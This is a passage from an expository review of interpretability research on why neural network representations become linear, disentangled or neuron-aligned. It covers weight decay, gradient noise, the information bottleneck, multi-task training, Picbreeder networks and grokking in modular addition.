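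Weight decay is a more direct penalty. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss counteracts the shrinking. *Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024) relates small weights to a layer's local rank, which is the number of independent small changes to the input that alter the layer's activity, averaged over the data. For a deep network that fits a regression dataset exactly with the smallest possible weights, the bound on the local rank of at least one layer approaches ‖W‖²/ε² as the number of layers grows. Here ‖W‖ is the most that the layer's weight matrix stretches any vector, and ε is the size below which an effect is ignored. If ‖W‖ is 2 and ε is 0.5, the bound approaches 16 directions, however many neurons the layer has. The result limits the number of directions in some layer of an ideal network, but it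 does not determine which directions they are.

Gradient noise helps to determine which directions survive. Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step is partly random. Recanatesi and colleagues approximate this by adding random noise of variance σ² to the output weights. Take a layer of two neurons whose output weights are 1 and 0, and let the target be 1. The average loss is then

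(1 − h₁)² + σ²(h₁² + h₂²)

The loss is lowest when h₁ = 1/(1 + σ²) and h₂ = 0. With σ = 0.1, h₁ is 0.99, so the network still performs the task almost perfectly. Activity in neuron 2 does not help with the task, and the noisy weights turn it into output errors, so training removes it. This effect would fill a gap in the multi-task theorem, which does not constrain activity that does not reach the outputs.

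Recanatesi and colleagues tested the idea by injecting extra noise into the weights of a seven-layer network during training, and the dimensionality of its representations fell more steeply from layer to layer. Their model treats the noise as equal and independent in all directions, though they note that real gradient noise is correlated. Training can also fail to remove irrelevant information, as in the tense experiment of Ravichander and colleagues, where networks kept a variable that was useless for their task. Compression is only part of what happens in a deep network, since the early layers of both image classifiers increased the dimensionality before later layers reduced it.

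The last candidate is networks' tendency to settle on simple functions even without a penalty. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay that collects evidence for this tendency, describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained the same image network on correct labels and on random ones. The network fitted both training sets almost perfectly, but it classified new images well only after training on the correct labels. It had enough capacity to memorise the correct labels too, so capacity alone can't explain why it found a solution that generalised.

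One argument is that training favours simple functions because more settings of the weights compute them. If a neuron never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the output, so a region of weight space computes the same function as a smaller network. The gradient is zero along directions within this region, which also makes it hard for training to leave. This would favour networks with fewer working parts, but a person might still be unable to read the parts that remain.

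### Noise balanced against weight decay

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, combine two of these pressures in their Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It concerns a fully connected layer that computes h = Wh′ from the previous layer's activity h′. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h, which is zero in any direction where a small change in activity would not affect the loss. The hypothesis compares three matrices:

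- H = E[hhᵀ], which describes how the activity varies across inputs
- G = E[ggᵀ], which describes the directions in which the activity affects the loss
- Z = WWᵀ, which describes the directions in which the weights produce activity

According to the hypothesis, training makes all three matrices proportional to one another, and does the same to the three corresponding matrices for h′. This gives six pairwise relations.

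The argument is that the activity eventually stops changing on average, so the effects of a training step on H must cancel:

z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) + ηz²G − 2γH = 0

Here η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of weight decay and z is the average squared length of h′. The first term comes from learning, the second is the spread that noisy steps add, and the third is the shrinkage from weight decay. In a direction that does not affect the loss, g is zero, so the first two terms vanish. Only the weight decay term remains, so the activity in that direction must be zero too.

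When all six relations hold, the activity has equal variance in every direction that the layer uses and none in the others. The identifiability theorems left open a mixing problem, where one neuron responded to size plus brightness and another to brightness alone. The hypothesis rules out this mixing if size and brightness are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, because the neurons would then have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. More generally, if the activity is a linear function of uncorrelated latent variables, each with its own independent direction, equal variance forces those directions to be orthogonal. The hypothesis could therefore explain why a linear representation would also be disentangled. It can't explain why the variables would align with single neurons, because rotating the activity leaves the variances equal.

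Strong compression can also delete a readable variable. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that fits its labels perfectly and meets a condition on its loss gradients, the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, where all members of a class produce the same activity in the last hidden layer. A probe of that layer could not distinguish an unusually wolf-like dog from any other dog. In the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, the activity keeps this difference. Which result applies depends on whether training ends with near-certainty about every training label or with calibrated uncertainty.

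The conditions for all six relations are hard to satisfy together because, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge, they imply that the weight updates have no random variation left, which small batches generally prevent. Even so, in an image classifier with 11 million weights, the correlation between the entries of the matrices exceeded 0.7 fairly early in training for the last two layers. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the agreement, as the theory predicts. Agreement tended to be weaker in earlier layers and in the convolutional layers of a network trained without labels. Ziyin and colleagues limit their claims to fully connected layers and mainly to the end of training.

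### Energy costs and single neurons

A penalty on activity can favour neurons that each encode a single factor, if activity can't be negative. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove this for a layer z = Me + b, where the factors e are independent, have mean zero and range from −a to a. They minimise the average of ‖z‖² over M and b, holding the total variance of the neurons constant so that the layer can't reduce the penalty by setting all activity to zero.

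If two factors, e₁ and e₂, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can reach −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to avoid negative activity. Its average squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean, which is 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29. A neuron that computes e₁ alone has the same variance but needs a bias of only 1, so its average squared activity is 1.33.

The general proof follows the same steps. Neuron j needs a bias of at least a(|M_j1| + |M_j2| + …), so the energy depends on the square of this sum. The square of a sum of absolute values exceeds the sum of the squares when more than one of the numbers is nonzero. The variance constraint fixes the sum of the squares over all neurons, so the energy is lowest when every neuron responds to at most one factor.

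This result gives axis alignment, which the previous arguments did not, but only because the architecture keeps activity from being negative. If activity could be negative, both neurons could have a bias of zero and would use the same energy. The result also depends on e₁ and e₂ being independent, because the bias of 1.4 is necessary only if e₁ = −1 can occur together with e₂ = 1.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, x = De, and must reconstruct x exactly from z. Its corrected form assumes that the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long, that the sum of the squared read-out weights is fixed, and that z is a linear function of the factors. The published version did not state the linearity assumption and required only that the read-out weights be finite. Whittington and colleagues have since given a counterexample to that version. The theorem therefore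 explains why linear representations would line up with neurons, but their linearity needs another explanation, such as the training targets.

In simulations, Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors. The hidden neurons separated the factors when training required non-negative activity and penalized both activity and weights, but mixed them when any one of these three constraints was removed. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not separate the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs to deeper networks, so that the early layers had to undo a nonlinearity, only the later layers separated the factors.

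The theory is harder to reconcile with the monkey recordings of Bernardi and colleagues, where few neurons responded to a single variable. Whittington and colleagues suggest that an animal with long practice at a small number of trial types may recognise each type without needing to separate the factors. Their simulations of rodent navigation fit the broader idea that the task affects whether neurons separate factors. Separate groups of neurons represented location and objects when the objects moved between environments, but neurons mixed the two when the objects always stayed in the same places.

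### Networks as short programs

The counting argument compares two ways of storing facts about objects, but networks also have to compute. *Deep learning as program synthesis* extends the argument to computation by proposing that training amounts to a search for short programs that explain the data. A program here is a composition of simple steps that each take only a few inputs. The theoretical model is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

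The essay's main example from a realistic network is Olah and colleagues' (2020) work on the image classifier InceptionV1. They traced a neuron that responds to cars back to neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The same edge detectors contribute to wheels, faces and buildings, so the network does not build separate detectors for each of its thousand categories. The essay also discusses grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a general method.

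The author concedes that two central parts of the proposal have no formal statement. The first is what it means for a network to contain a particular program. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so a network that has some subroutine can be changed smoothly into one that lacks it, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. The second is how gradient descent, which follows only the local slope of the loss, could favour short programs and find them in a reasonable time.

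In reply to a reader, the author also gives a case in which training can't find a short program. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from random numbers. If gradient descent could learn such functions from examples in reasonable time, it could break modern cryptography. Training therefore doesn't find the shortest program in general. At best, it finds short programs that it can reach through a series of small improvements.

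The proposal does not establish that compression makes representations readable either. Its author considers the clean examples unusually legible and attributes this to strong constraints, such as the sparse connections of convolutional networks and heavy regularisation. The essay compares interpretability research to trying to understand a games computer by recording from its transistors. One transistor may help to calculate a score, draw a figure and play a sound, so it has no readable role of its own, even though the machine is running a well-organised program. On this view, compression would produce structure, but researchers might need different tools to read it.

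### Shared representations in different models

If training leads different networks to the same simple solution, their representations should resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It offers three hypotheses about the cause, with different consequences for readability.

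The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks narrows the set of representations it can learn. This is closer to the supervision account than to the compression account. It implies that variables needed by many tasks will be present in the network's activity, but they will be linearly decodable only if the tasks or the output function also constrain their format.

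The capacity hypothesis is that larger models are more likely to converge on similar representations, because a wider range of possible functions is more likely to include the best one. This conflicts with the idea that a shortage of neurons produces good structure. If the hypothesis is right, small networks may differ from one another because none of them can reach the best solution, and a large network will be readable only if the best solution is readable.

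The simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks tend to fit data in simple ways, and that larger networks do so more strongly. It is the closest of the three hypotheses to the compression account, and both explain readability only if simple solutions are readable.

Huh and colleagues derive a specific endpoint for networks that learn which observations occur near each other. In an idealised world where every image and every piece of text corresponds exactly to one event, training leads to

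f(x_a) · f(x_b) = ln [P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b))] + constant

where the P's are the probabilities of observing the two things together and separately. If red and orange occur together three times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 1.1, whether the network learns from images or from text. The two networks therefore end up with the same inner products. But a rotation leaves all inner products unchanged, so this kind of convergence can't explain why a variable would have its own neuron. Real images and text also contain different information, and Huh and colleagues accept that the exact result does not cover such cases. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still do not agree on what the representations converge to.

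Researchers also disagree about whether limited resources help representations converge. Huh and colleagues suggest that limits on energy or computing power could lead specialised systems to adopt shortcuts that other systems do not share. Vafidis and colleagues expect such limits to aid convergence as long as the tasks cover all the latent variables, because penalising activity would remove whatever the tasks do not need. The two views are compatible if scarcity favours shared structure under broad training and shortcuts under narrow training.

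### The information-bottleneck dispute

The best-known claim that networks compress their inputs uses mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed tracking how much information each layer T carries about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct output, I(T;Y). They suggested that each layer should keep I(T;Y) high while reducing I(X;T), a trade-off known as the information bottleneck.

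Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training has two phases. The layers gain information about the input during a short fitting phase, then lose it during a much longer compression phase that begins once the training error is small. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to gradient noise. When the average gradient becomes small, the weights move mostly at random within the region where the error stays low, and this movement removes details that the output does not need.

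Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied that the second phase depends on the activation function. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) summarises their argument that the phase comes from the flat ends of the S-shaped tanh function and does not appear with ReLU. If we estimate information by sorting activity into bins of width 0.1, the tanh outputs for inputs of 2 and 4 are 0.964 and 0.999, which fall in the same bin, while the ReLU outputs are 2 and 4, which fall in different bins. As the weights grow during training, more tanh neurons reach the flat ends, so the estimated information falls even though the neurons still respond differently to different inputs.

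Later results are mixed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* found both phases in a ReLU network for handwritten digits, contrary to Saxe and colleagues. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used another estimator on a network with noise in its layers. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to differ between layers. Patel and Shwartz Ziv measured local rank instead and found that it fell late in training in two small networks. They argue that a lower local rank goes with less information about the input, but leave a formal link beyond Gaussian data to future work. These studies support some late loss of dimensions in certain networks, but not a universal compression phase.

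Even if every network went through a compression phase during training, that would not explain why its representations are readable, because mutual information does not depend on how a layer encodes the information it keeps. Any reversible transformation of the layer's activity T leaves its mutual information with the input, I(X;T), and with the label, I(T;Y), unchanged. A network could discard every detail its task does not require and still store the rest in a form that no linear probe can decode.

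## Experiments that change the tasks

The supervision and compression accounts both predict that a network will become more readable as it learns more tasks that depend on the same latent variables. Several groups have tested this by changing the number of tasks and measuring hidden activity.

### From one task to ten

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained feedforward networks on objects described by five latent variables. To make sure the inputs did not already have an abstract structure, they first trained a separate network to scramble the five variables into activity patterns that varied in as many directions as possible but still allowed the variables to be reconstructed. Only about 4% of this network's units were active for a given object, and the patterns spread over roughly 190 dimensions.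 A linear decoder fitted on objects from one half of the latent space worked well on that half and badly on the other.

The main network received these patterns and learned to answer yes-or-no questions, each defined by a random flat boundary in the latent space. Johnston and Fusi applied two tests to its last hidden layer. In the first, they fitted a linear classifier to a new question using objects from one half of the latent space, and tested it on the other half. The second test did the same with a linear regression that predicted the value of one latent variable. This test is stricter because the network's training labels indicated only which side of each boundary an object was on. The regression's score, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

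After training on one task, the network placed all objects along a single line, with one clump for "yes" and one for "no", and discarded most other information. With two tasks, the activity was mainly two-dimensional. The classifier's accuracy on the unfamiliar half passed 90% at eight tasks, and the regression's r² passed 0.8 at nine. With ten tasks, learning a new question from a few examples worked almost as well from the hidden layer as from the five latent variables.

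The tasks did not strictly require this change of format. Because the scrambled input had so many dimensions, a linear classifier could already answer most such questions from it, so the network could have passed the patterns on almost unchanged. Johnston and Fusi explain the change by analysing a simplified network with a linear output, whose loss for an object x is

½ ‖sign(Ax) − W r(x)‖²

Here r(x) is the hidden activity, W contains the output weights, each row of A defines one task's boundary, and sign gives +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Gradient descent lowers this loss by strengthening the patterns in r(x) that match the labels.

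The labels of different tasks are correlated. If two boundaries pass through the centre of the latent space at 60 degrees to each other, their tasks have the same answer for two-thirds of the objects. With the normally distributed latent variables used here, a weighted sum of the variables accounts for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in each label. This linear part of the labels has at most five dimensions, however many tasks there are. The other 36% is spread over many other dimensions, whose number grows with the number of latent variables. Training therefore strengthens the linear part the most. This fits Johnston and Fusi's finding that representations were less abstract with fewer latent variables.

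The effect survived several changes to the tasks. When one answer was much more common than the other, both tests passed their thresholds at nine tasks. When each task applied only to part of the latent space, both passed at fourteen. But the effect also depended on the inputs. Johnston and Fusi generated inputs with random smooth functions and varied how quickly those functions changed with the latent variables. When the functions changed fastest, the regression test stayed at chance after training on fifteen tasks, although the classifier did well. The multi-task theorem assumes that the network can recover the latent variables from its inputs.

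### Noisy evidence, recurrent networks and transformers

The theorem also requires noise, which Johnston and Fusi's inputs lacked. Vafidis and colleagues therefore trained networks on sequences of 20 noisy observations of a hidden point. Most of their experiments used two latent variables, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A fixed network with random weights mixed the coordinates before the trained network received them. The main trained network was recurrent, so it processed the sequence one step at a time and carried its activity from each step to the next. At the end of the sequence, it output answers to all the questions at once.

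The researchers fitted a linear decoder for the hidden point's coordinates on three quadrants of the latent space and tested it on the fourth. Across five recurrent networks, the median r² was 0.96 on the fourth quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four. These scores are close to the maximum, since even an ideal observer would have an r² of only about 0.98. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and averaging 20 observations leaves an error with a variance of 0.2²/20 = 0.002.

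Scores rose with the number of tasks, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar quadrants narrowed. When Vafidis and colleagues increased the number of latent variables, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables, as expected from the theorem. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, recurrent networks improved sharply with few variables and more gradually with many. The number of tasks needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. This is encouraging for the supervision account, because the number of regions to tell apart grows much faster than the number of variables. Ten variables divide the latent space into 1,024 regions by their signs alone.

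The researchers also trained small transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can directly use all the earlier observations in a sequence. The small transformers performed almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables. The directions for different variables were also close to perpendicular at that point, whereas in recurrent networks they became nearly perpendicular only when tasks far outnumbered variables. The theorem doesn't predict this difference between architectures. The near-perpendicular directions in the transformers are also weak evidence by themselves, because random directions in a layer of 64 neurons are typically within about 7 degrees of perpendicular.

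In both designs, neurons responded to a mixture of the two variables. The recurrent networks used ReLU, so their activity could not be negative, and only about 10% of their neurons were active at a time. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, non-negative activity was not enough to separate the variables without added penalties. The mixed responses are consistent with that result, because Vafidis and colleagues used an optimiser's default settings with no weight decay. Their experiments support multi-task training as a cause of abstraction, but not of axis alignment, in which each variable has its own neurons.

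### Random tasks on images

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, looked for axis alignment in networks trained on images. They used three image collections with known factors such as shape, size and position: dSprites (flat white shapes), Shapes3D (solid objects in a coloured room) and MPI3D (objects held by a robot arm). For each collection, they created ten tasks by feeding the true factors into ten networks with random weights. The trained network had to predict the number each random network produced, using only the image. The targets therefore depended on the factors in complicated, nonlinear ways, whereas the other experiments used flat boundaries.

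The network had a shared encoder that turned an image into a short vector, followed by a separate group of layers, called a head, for each task. Maziarka and colleagues compared this design with networks trained on a single task and with networks that predicted all ten targets through one head. The table gives the results on one of their measures, the FactorVAE score. To compute it, the experimenter holds one factor constant while the others vary and finds the neuron in the short vector whose activity varies least. A simple classifier then predicts the constant factor from the identity of that neuron, and the score is the classifier's accuracy.

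| Training | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task (average of ten networks) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Ten tasks, one head | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Ten tasks, ten heads | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Training on ten tasks raised the score on all three collections, but the representations were still far from having one neuron per factor. The mutual information gap, a stricter measure on which 1 is perfect, compares how much information the best and second-best neurons carry about each factor. It never exceeded 0.08 in the ten-task networks. FactorVAE, a method designed to separate factors, reached 0.27 on dSprites and 0.25 on Shapes3D. Maziarka and colleagues also report a FactorVAE score of 0.00 for untrained networks. Guessing would score about 0.2 on dSprites, which has five factors, so the zero more likely reflects a failure of the measure than a property of untrained networks.

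Their clearest result came from measuring how much information the vectors contained, by freezing each encoder and training a new network to rebuild the original image from its output. On dSprites, the error was 36 for the ten-task encoder, 308 for an untrained one and 326 for a single-task one. Training on one task therefore left slightly less recoverable information than no training, which fits the supervision account of decodability.

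Another experiment tested whether disentangled inputs make the ten tasks easier to learn, as they should if training produces disentangled representations because they help with the tasks. Heads that received the true factors had the lowest error on Shapes3D and MPI3D, but the highest on dSprites. Heads that received FactorVAE's output did worse on all three collections than heads that received the output of a plain autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input. Yet FactorVAE's output was more disentangled on most measures. Maziarka and colleagues could not tell whether these results arose because existing methods disentangle the factors poorly or because disentanglement has little practical value.

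### One image and one objective

At the other extreme, a network may have a single fixed objective. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw one picture. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so researchers can display its activity as a picture and see everything the neuron does, which is impossible for a language model.

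The comparison used CPPNs from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation made by random changes to the parents' networks. Networks started small and grew as some of these changes added neurons and connections. Visitors had no set goal and could build on each other's published pictures. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

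Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an equivalent one with standard fully connected layers. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The resulting picture looked identical. They compared the two networks by displaying every neuron's activity and by sweeping weights (gradually changing one weight while watching the picture).

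In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features of the skull such as the eyes and mouth. The network needed only 24 distinct patterns of activity. Changing single weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the activity became symmetric only at the output. Changing its weights distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Networks for a butterfly and an apple differed similarly. In the Picbreeder apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side without affecting the rest.

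Kumar and colleagues call the representations learned by gradient descent "fractured" and "entangled". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. For example, a fractured network that draws a symmetric face would have one set of neurons for the left eye and another for the right, so changing one set would leave the other eye unchanged. A network that isn't fractured could calculate each pixel's distance from the midline and use the same neurons for both sides. A representation is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, for example if a weight that widens the mouth also moves the eyes. These terms describe how the network computes the picture as well as what a layer represents, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure them with linear probes or abstraction scores.

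A rotated representation could look disordered neuron by neuron and still be abstract, so the researchers displayed each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. This made the representation look slightly more organised, but still much less organised than the Picbreeder network's. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull usually kept its symmetry, while the other skull did not. Networks with only ReLU neurons also had disordered representations, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in CPPNs did not cause the disorder.

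Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper and do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. They expect other methods to produce them too when pursuing a single fixed objective. In an earlier experiment that supports this expectation, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to match Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing which pictures to evolve. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues also accept that more data, a different architecture or suitable regularisation might reduce the problem. Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They note that correct answers can't show whether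 GPT-4 uses one mechanism for both.

The comparison also rests on only three pictures, and the researchers judged organisation by eye, without a numerical measure. The two kinds of network differed in much more than the number of objectives. The Picbreeder networks had fewer connections, grew from simple beginnings, and produced symmetric images long before those images looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this order of learning matters most, because later features could build on the symmetry. If so, the history of training is a cause of readable structure that none of the three accounts emphasises.

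### Picbreeder with AI models choosing

Running Picbreeder again under controlled conditions would be a direct way to separate these differences. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which vision-language models, which accept both images and text, replace the human visitors. Kumar also co-wrote the paper. The models chose pictures to build on, selected parents for 20 generations, and then published a result with a title. Each run produced an archive of 2,000 pictures, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

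They measured each archive's variety by how widely its pictures, and written captions for them, spread out in other trained models' representations. The table compares the human archive with archives produced by several kinds of selection.

| Who chose | Variety of images | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
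| AI model, 1,000 written personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With standard settings, the AI model produced hardly more variety than random choice, though its pictures resembled recognisable objects more closely. Giving the model a different personality in each session, from a pool of 1,000, brought variety close to the human level. But 10–20% of the pictures in archives with many personalities were noisy patterns with no clear subject, and these may have inflated the scores. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones also increased variety without making the pictures less recognisable. A longer memory of earlier choices did not help consistently.

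Earle and colleagues state that they aimed to reproduce Picbreeder's conditions, not the quality of its representations. They scored the pictures without examining the neurons inside the networks, so their study can't confirm or refute the claims about fractured networks. But it makes it possible to test those claims by varying who chooses the pictures, how long each session lasts and whether there is a fixed target, then inspecting the networks as Kumar and colleagues did.

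### Why the number of tasks can't separate two explanations

Adding tasks changes both the information needed to produce the targets and the savings available from sharing directions between tasks. In Johnston and Fusi's experiment, three tasks depend on at most three combinations of the five latent variables, so the network needs only those combinations, and three directions are also the most compact way to represent them. Ten tasks with varied boundaries depend on all five variables, so the network needs all five to produce the targets, as the supervision account requires. Five shared directions can also replace ten separate ones, which is the kind of saving the compression account relies on. Both accounts therefore predict that abstraction will appear once there are more tasks than variables, and the observed thresholds of eight and nine tasks don't favour either.

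The Picbreeder comparison has a similar problem. Visitors' changing interests gave the evolving networks many different aims, while starting small and growing slowly kept the networks economical. Kumar and colleagues distinguish good organisation from compression in principle. The shortest description of one skull need not include an independent control for its jaw, because a single still picture doesn't require the jaw to move. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually develops a shared mechanism for symmetry. We would learn about fracture from this experiment, but each added skull would again increase both the demands on the network and the benefit of sharing.

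Some of the manipulations in these studies reduce the problem. Johnston and Fusi divided the latent space into a grid and randomly labelled each cell "yes" or "no". With five variables and two divisions of each, the grid has 2⁵ = 32 cells, and two tasks made this way typically have a correlation of about 0.18. With three divisions, there are 243 cells and the typical correlation is about 0.06, compared with about 0.3 for tasks with flat boundaries through the centre. Networks trained on fifteen grid tasks did not develop strongly abstract representations, so having many outputs is not enough, even when they all depend on the latent variables. This result rules out a crude version of either account but not the more careful versions, because grid tasks don't reward a linear code for the variables and have little common structure to share.

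Mixing the two kinds of task is more informative. Johnston and Fusi kept fifteen tasks with flat boundaries, which favour a linear code, and added grid tasks. The representation became moderately less abstract, though it remained strongly abstract with more than 45 grid tasks. It should have become more abstract if the number of tasks alone produced abstraction. The supervision account easily explains the decline, because each grid task requires some nonlinear activity of its own. The decline is weaker evidence against the compression account if the hidden layer had neurons to spare, because adding tasks would then not have made neurons much scarcer.

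Representations still became abstract when every layer was as wide as the input, which suggests that a shortage of neurons was not the cause. Changing the width and depth had only minor effects, as did penalties on the hidden layer's activity, although these made the activity sparser. None of these changes removes gradient descent's tendency towards simple solutions. The analysis of label correlations suggests that this tendency could matter because gradient descent most strongly reinforces the patterns that many tasks share.

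Johnston and Fusi also varied how many tasks each training example was labeled for. With only one label per example, the classifier test passed its threshold at eleven tasks and the regression test at fourteen, compared with eight and nine before. A network can therefore develop abstract representations without labels for many tasks on the same object. Since all the tasks use the same hidden layer, the network can combine what it learns from different objects. Sharing the layer is clearly part of the explanation, but training as a whole still includes every task, so the result doesn't show that sharing would be enough without the demands of those tasks.

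The one-head and ten-head networks were trained on the same targets. Just over half of the gain in FactorVAE score over single-task training was already present with one head. The rest came from giving each task its own head, so the targets can't explain it. One plausible explanation is that a single head can untangle the factors once for all ten tasks, whereas ten heads would each have to do so, which makes it more useful for the shared encoder to do it first. But ten heads also have far more weights than one, and the arrangement of layers is itself an architectural choice. Maziarka and colleagues trained each design only three times, and on dSprites the difference between 0.42 and 0.50 was smaller than the variation between runs with ten heads.

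Vafidis and colleagues held the number of tasks constant and varied the noise in the training data, but always tested at the original noise level. More training noise made the decoders work better in unfamiliar quadrants, and with enough of it, networks trained on three tasks matched networks trained on twelve. This fits the theorem, in which the outputs carry information about distances from a boundary only while noise keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The result favours the supervision account, but not conclusively, because noisy inputs also act as regularisation by making a network rely less on fine details.

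## Experiments that change the pressure to compress

Researchers can change the limits on a network while keeping its targets fixed. They have varied the penalty on large weights, the number of neurons and the number of connections. These experiments can help separate compression from supervision, which varying the number of tasks can't do.

### Addition on a circle

The best-studied task for this purpose is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. Small networks trained on only some of the possible pairs often show grokking, in which their accuracy on the other pairs rises suddenly to nearly 100% long after they have memorised the training pairs.

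Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for P = 113. The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle:

1. For a frequency k, it converts a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does the same for b.
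2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Take P = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, whose remainder is 2. With k = 1, each whole number is a step of 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, or two steps around the circle. The candidate answers then get these scores:

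| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score from k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With P = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, so using several helps a lot. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies.

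This network is readable in several senses. The cosines and sines of the summed angles lie along ten linear directions in the activity of its 512 neurons. The network uses these directions, since removing them made it do worse than uniform guessing. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output scores lowered the loss by 70%. Single neurons are partly readable too, since 433 closely follow a function of one frequency, though each responds to both a and b. A person can also follow the computation step by step. But most people would look for different variables. A probe for a direction along which the sum increases would fail, because 112 and 0 are neighbours on the circle.

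### What weight decay changes

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its development before it affected test accuracy. Throughout training, they removed the five frequencies from the output scores and measured how much the loss on the training pairs rose. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the pairs and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen pairs (the test loss) hardly changed. Test loss then fell suddenly, after the circular algorithm was already in place. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The sum of squared weights fell during both later stages.

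Without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs and never developed the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues report that weaker decay delays grokking, but the average times in their appendix (about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0) imply the opposite and may have been swapped. For P = 53, networks did not generalise with a decay of 1 but did with a decay of 5. They suggest that memorising incurs a smaller weight penalty when there are fewer pairs, so decay must be stronger to favour the general solution.

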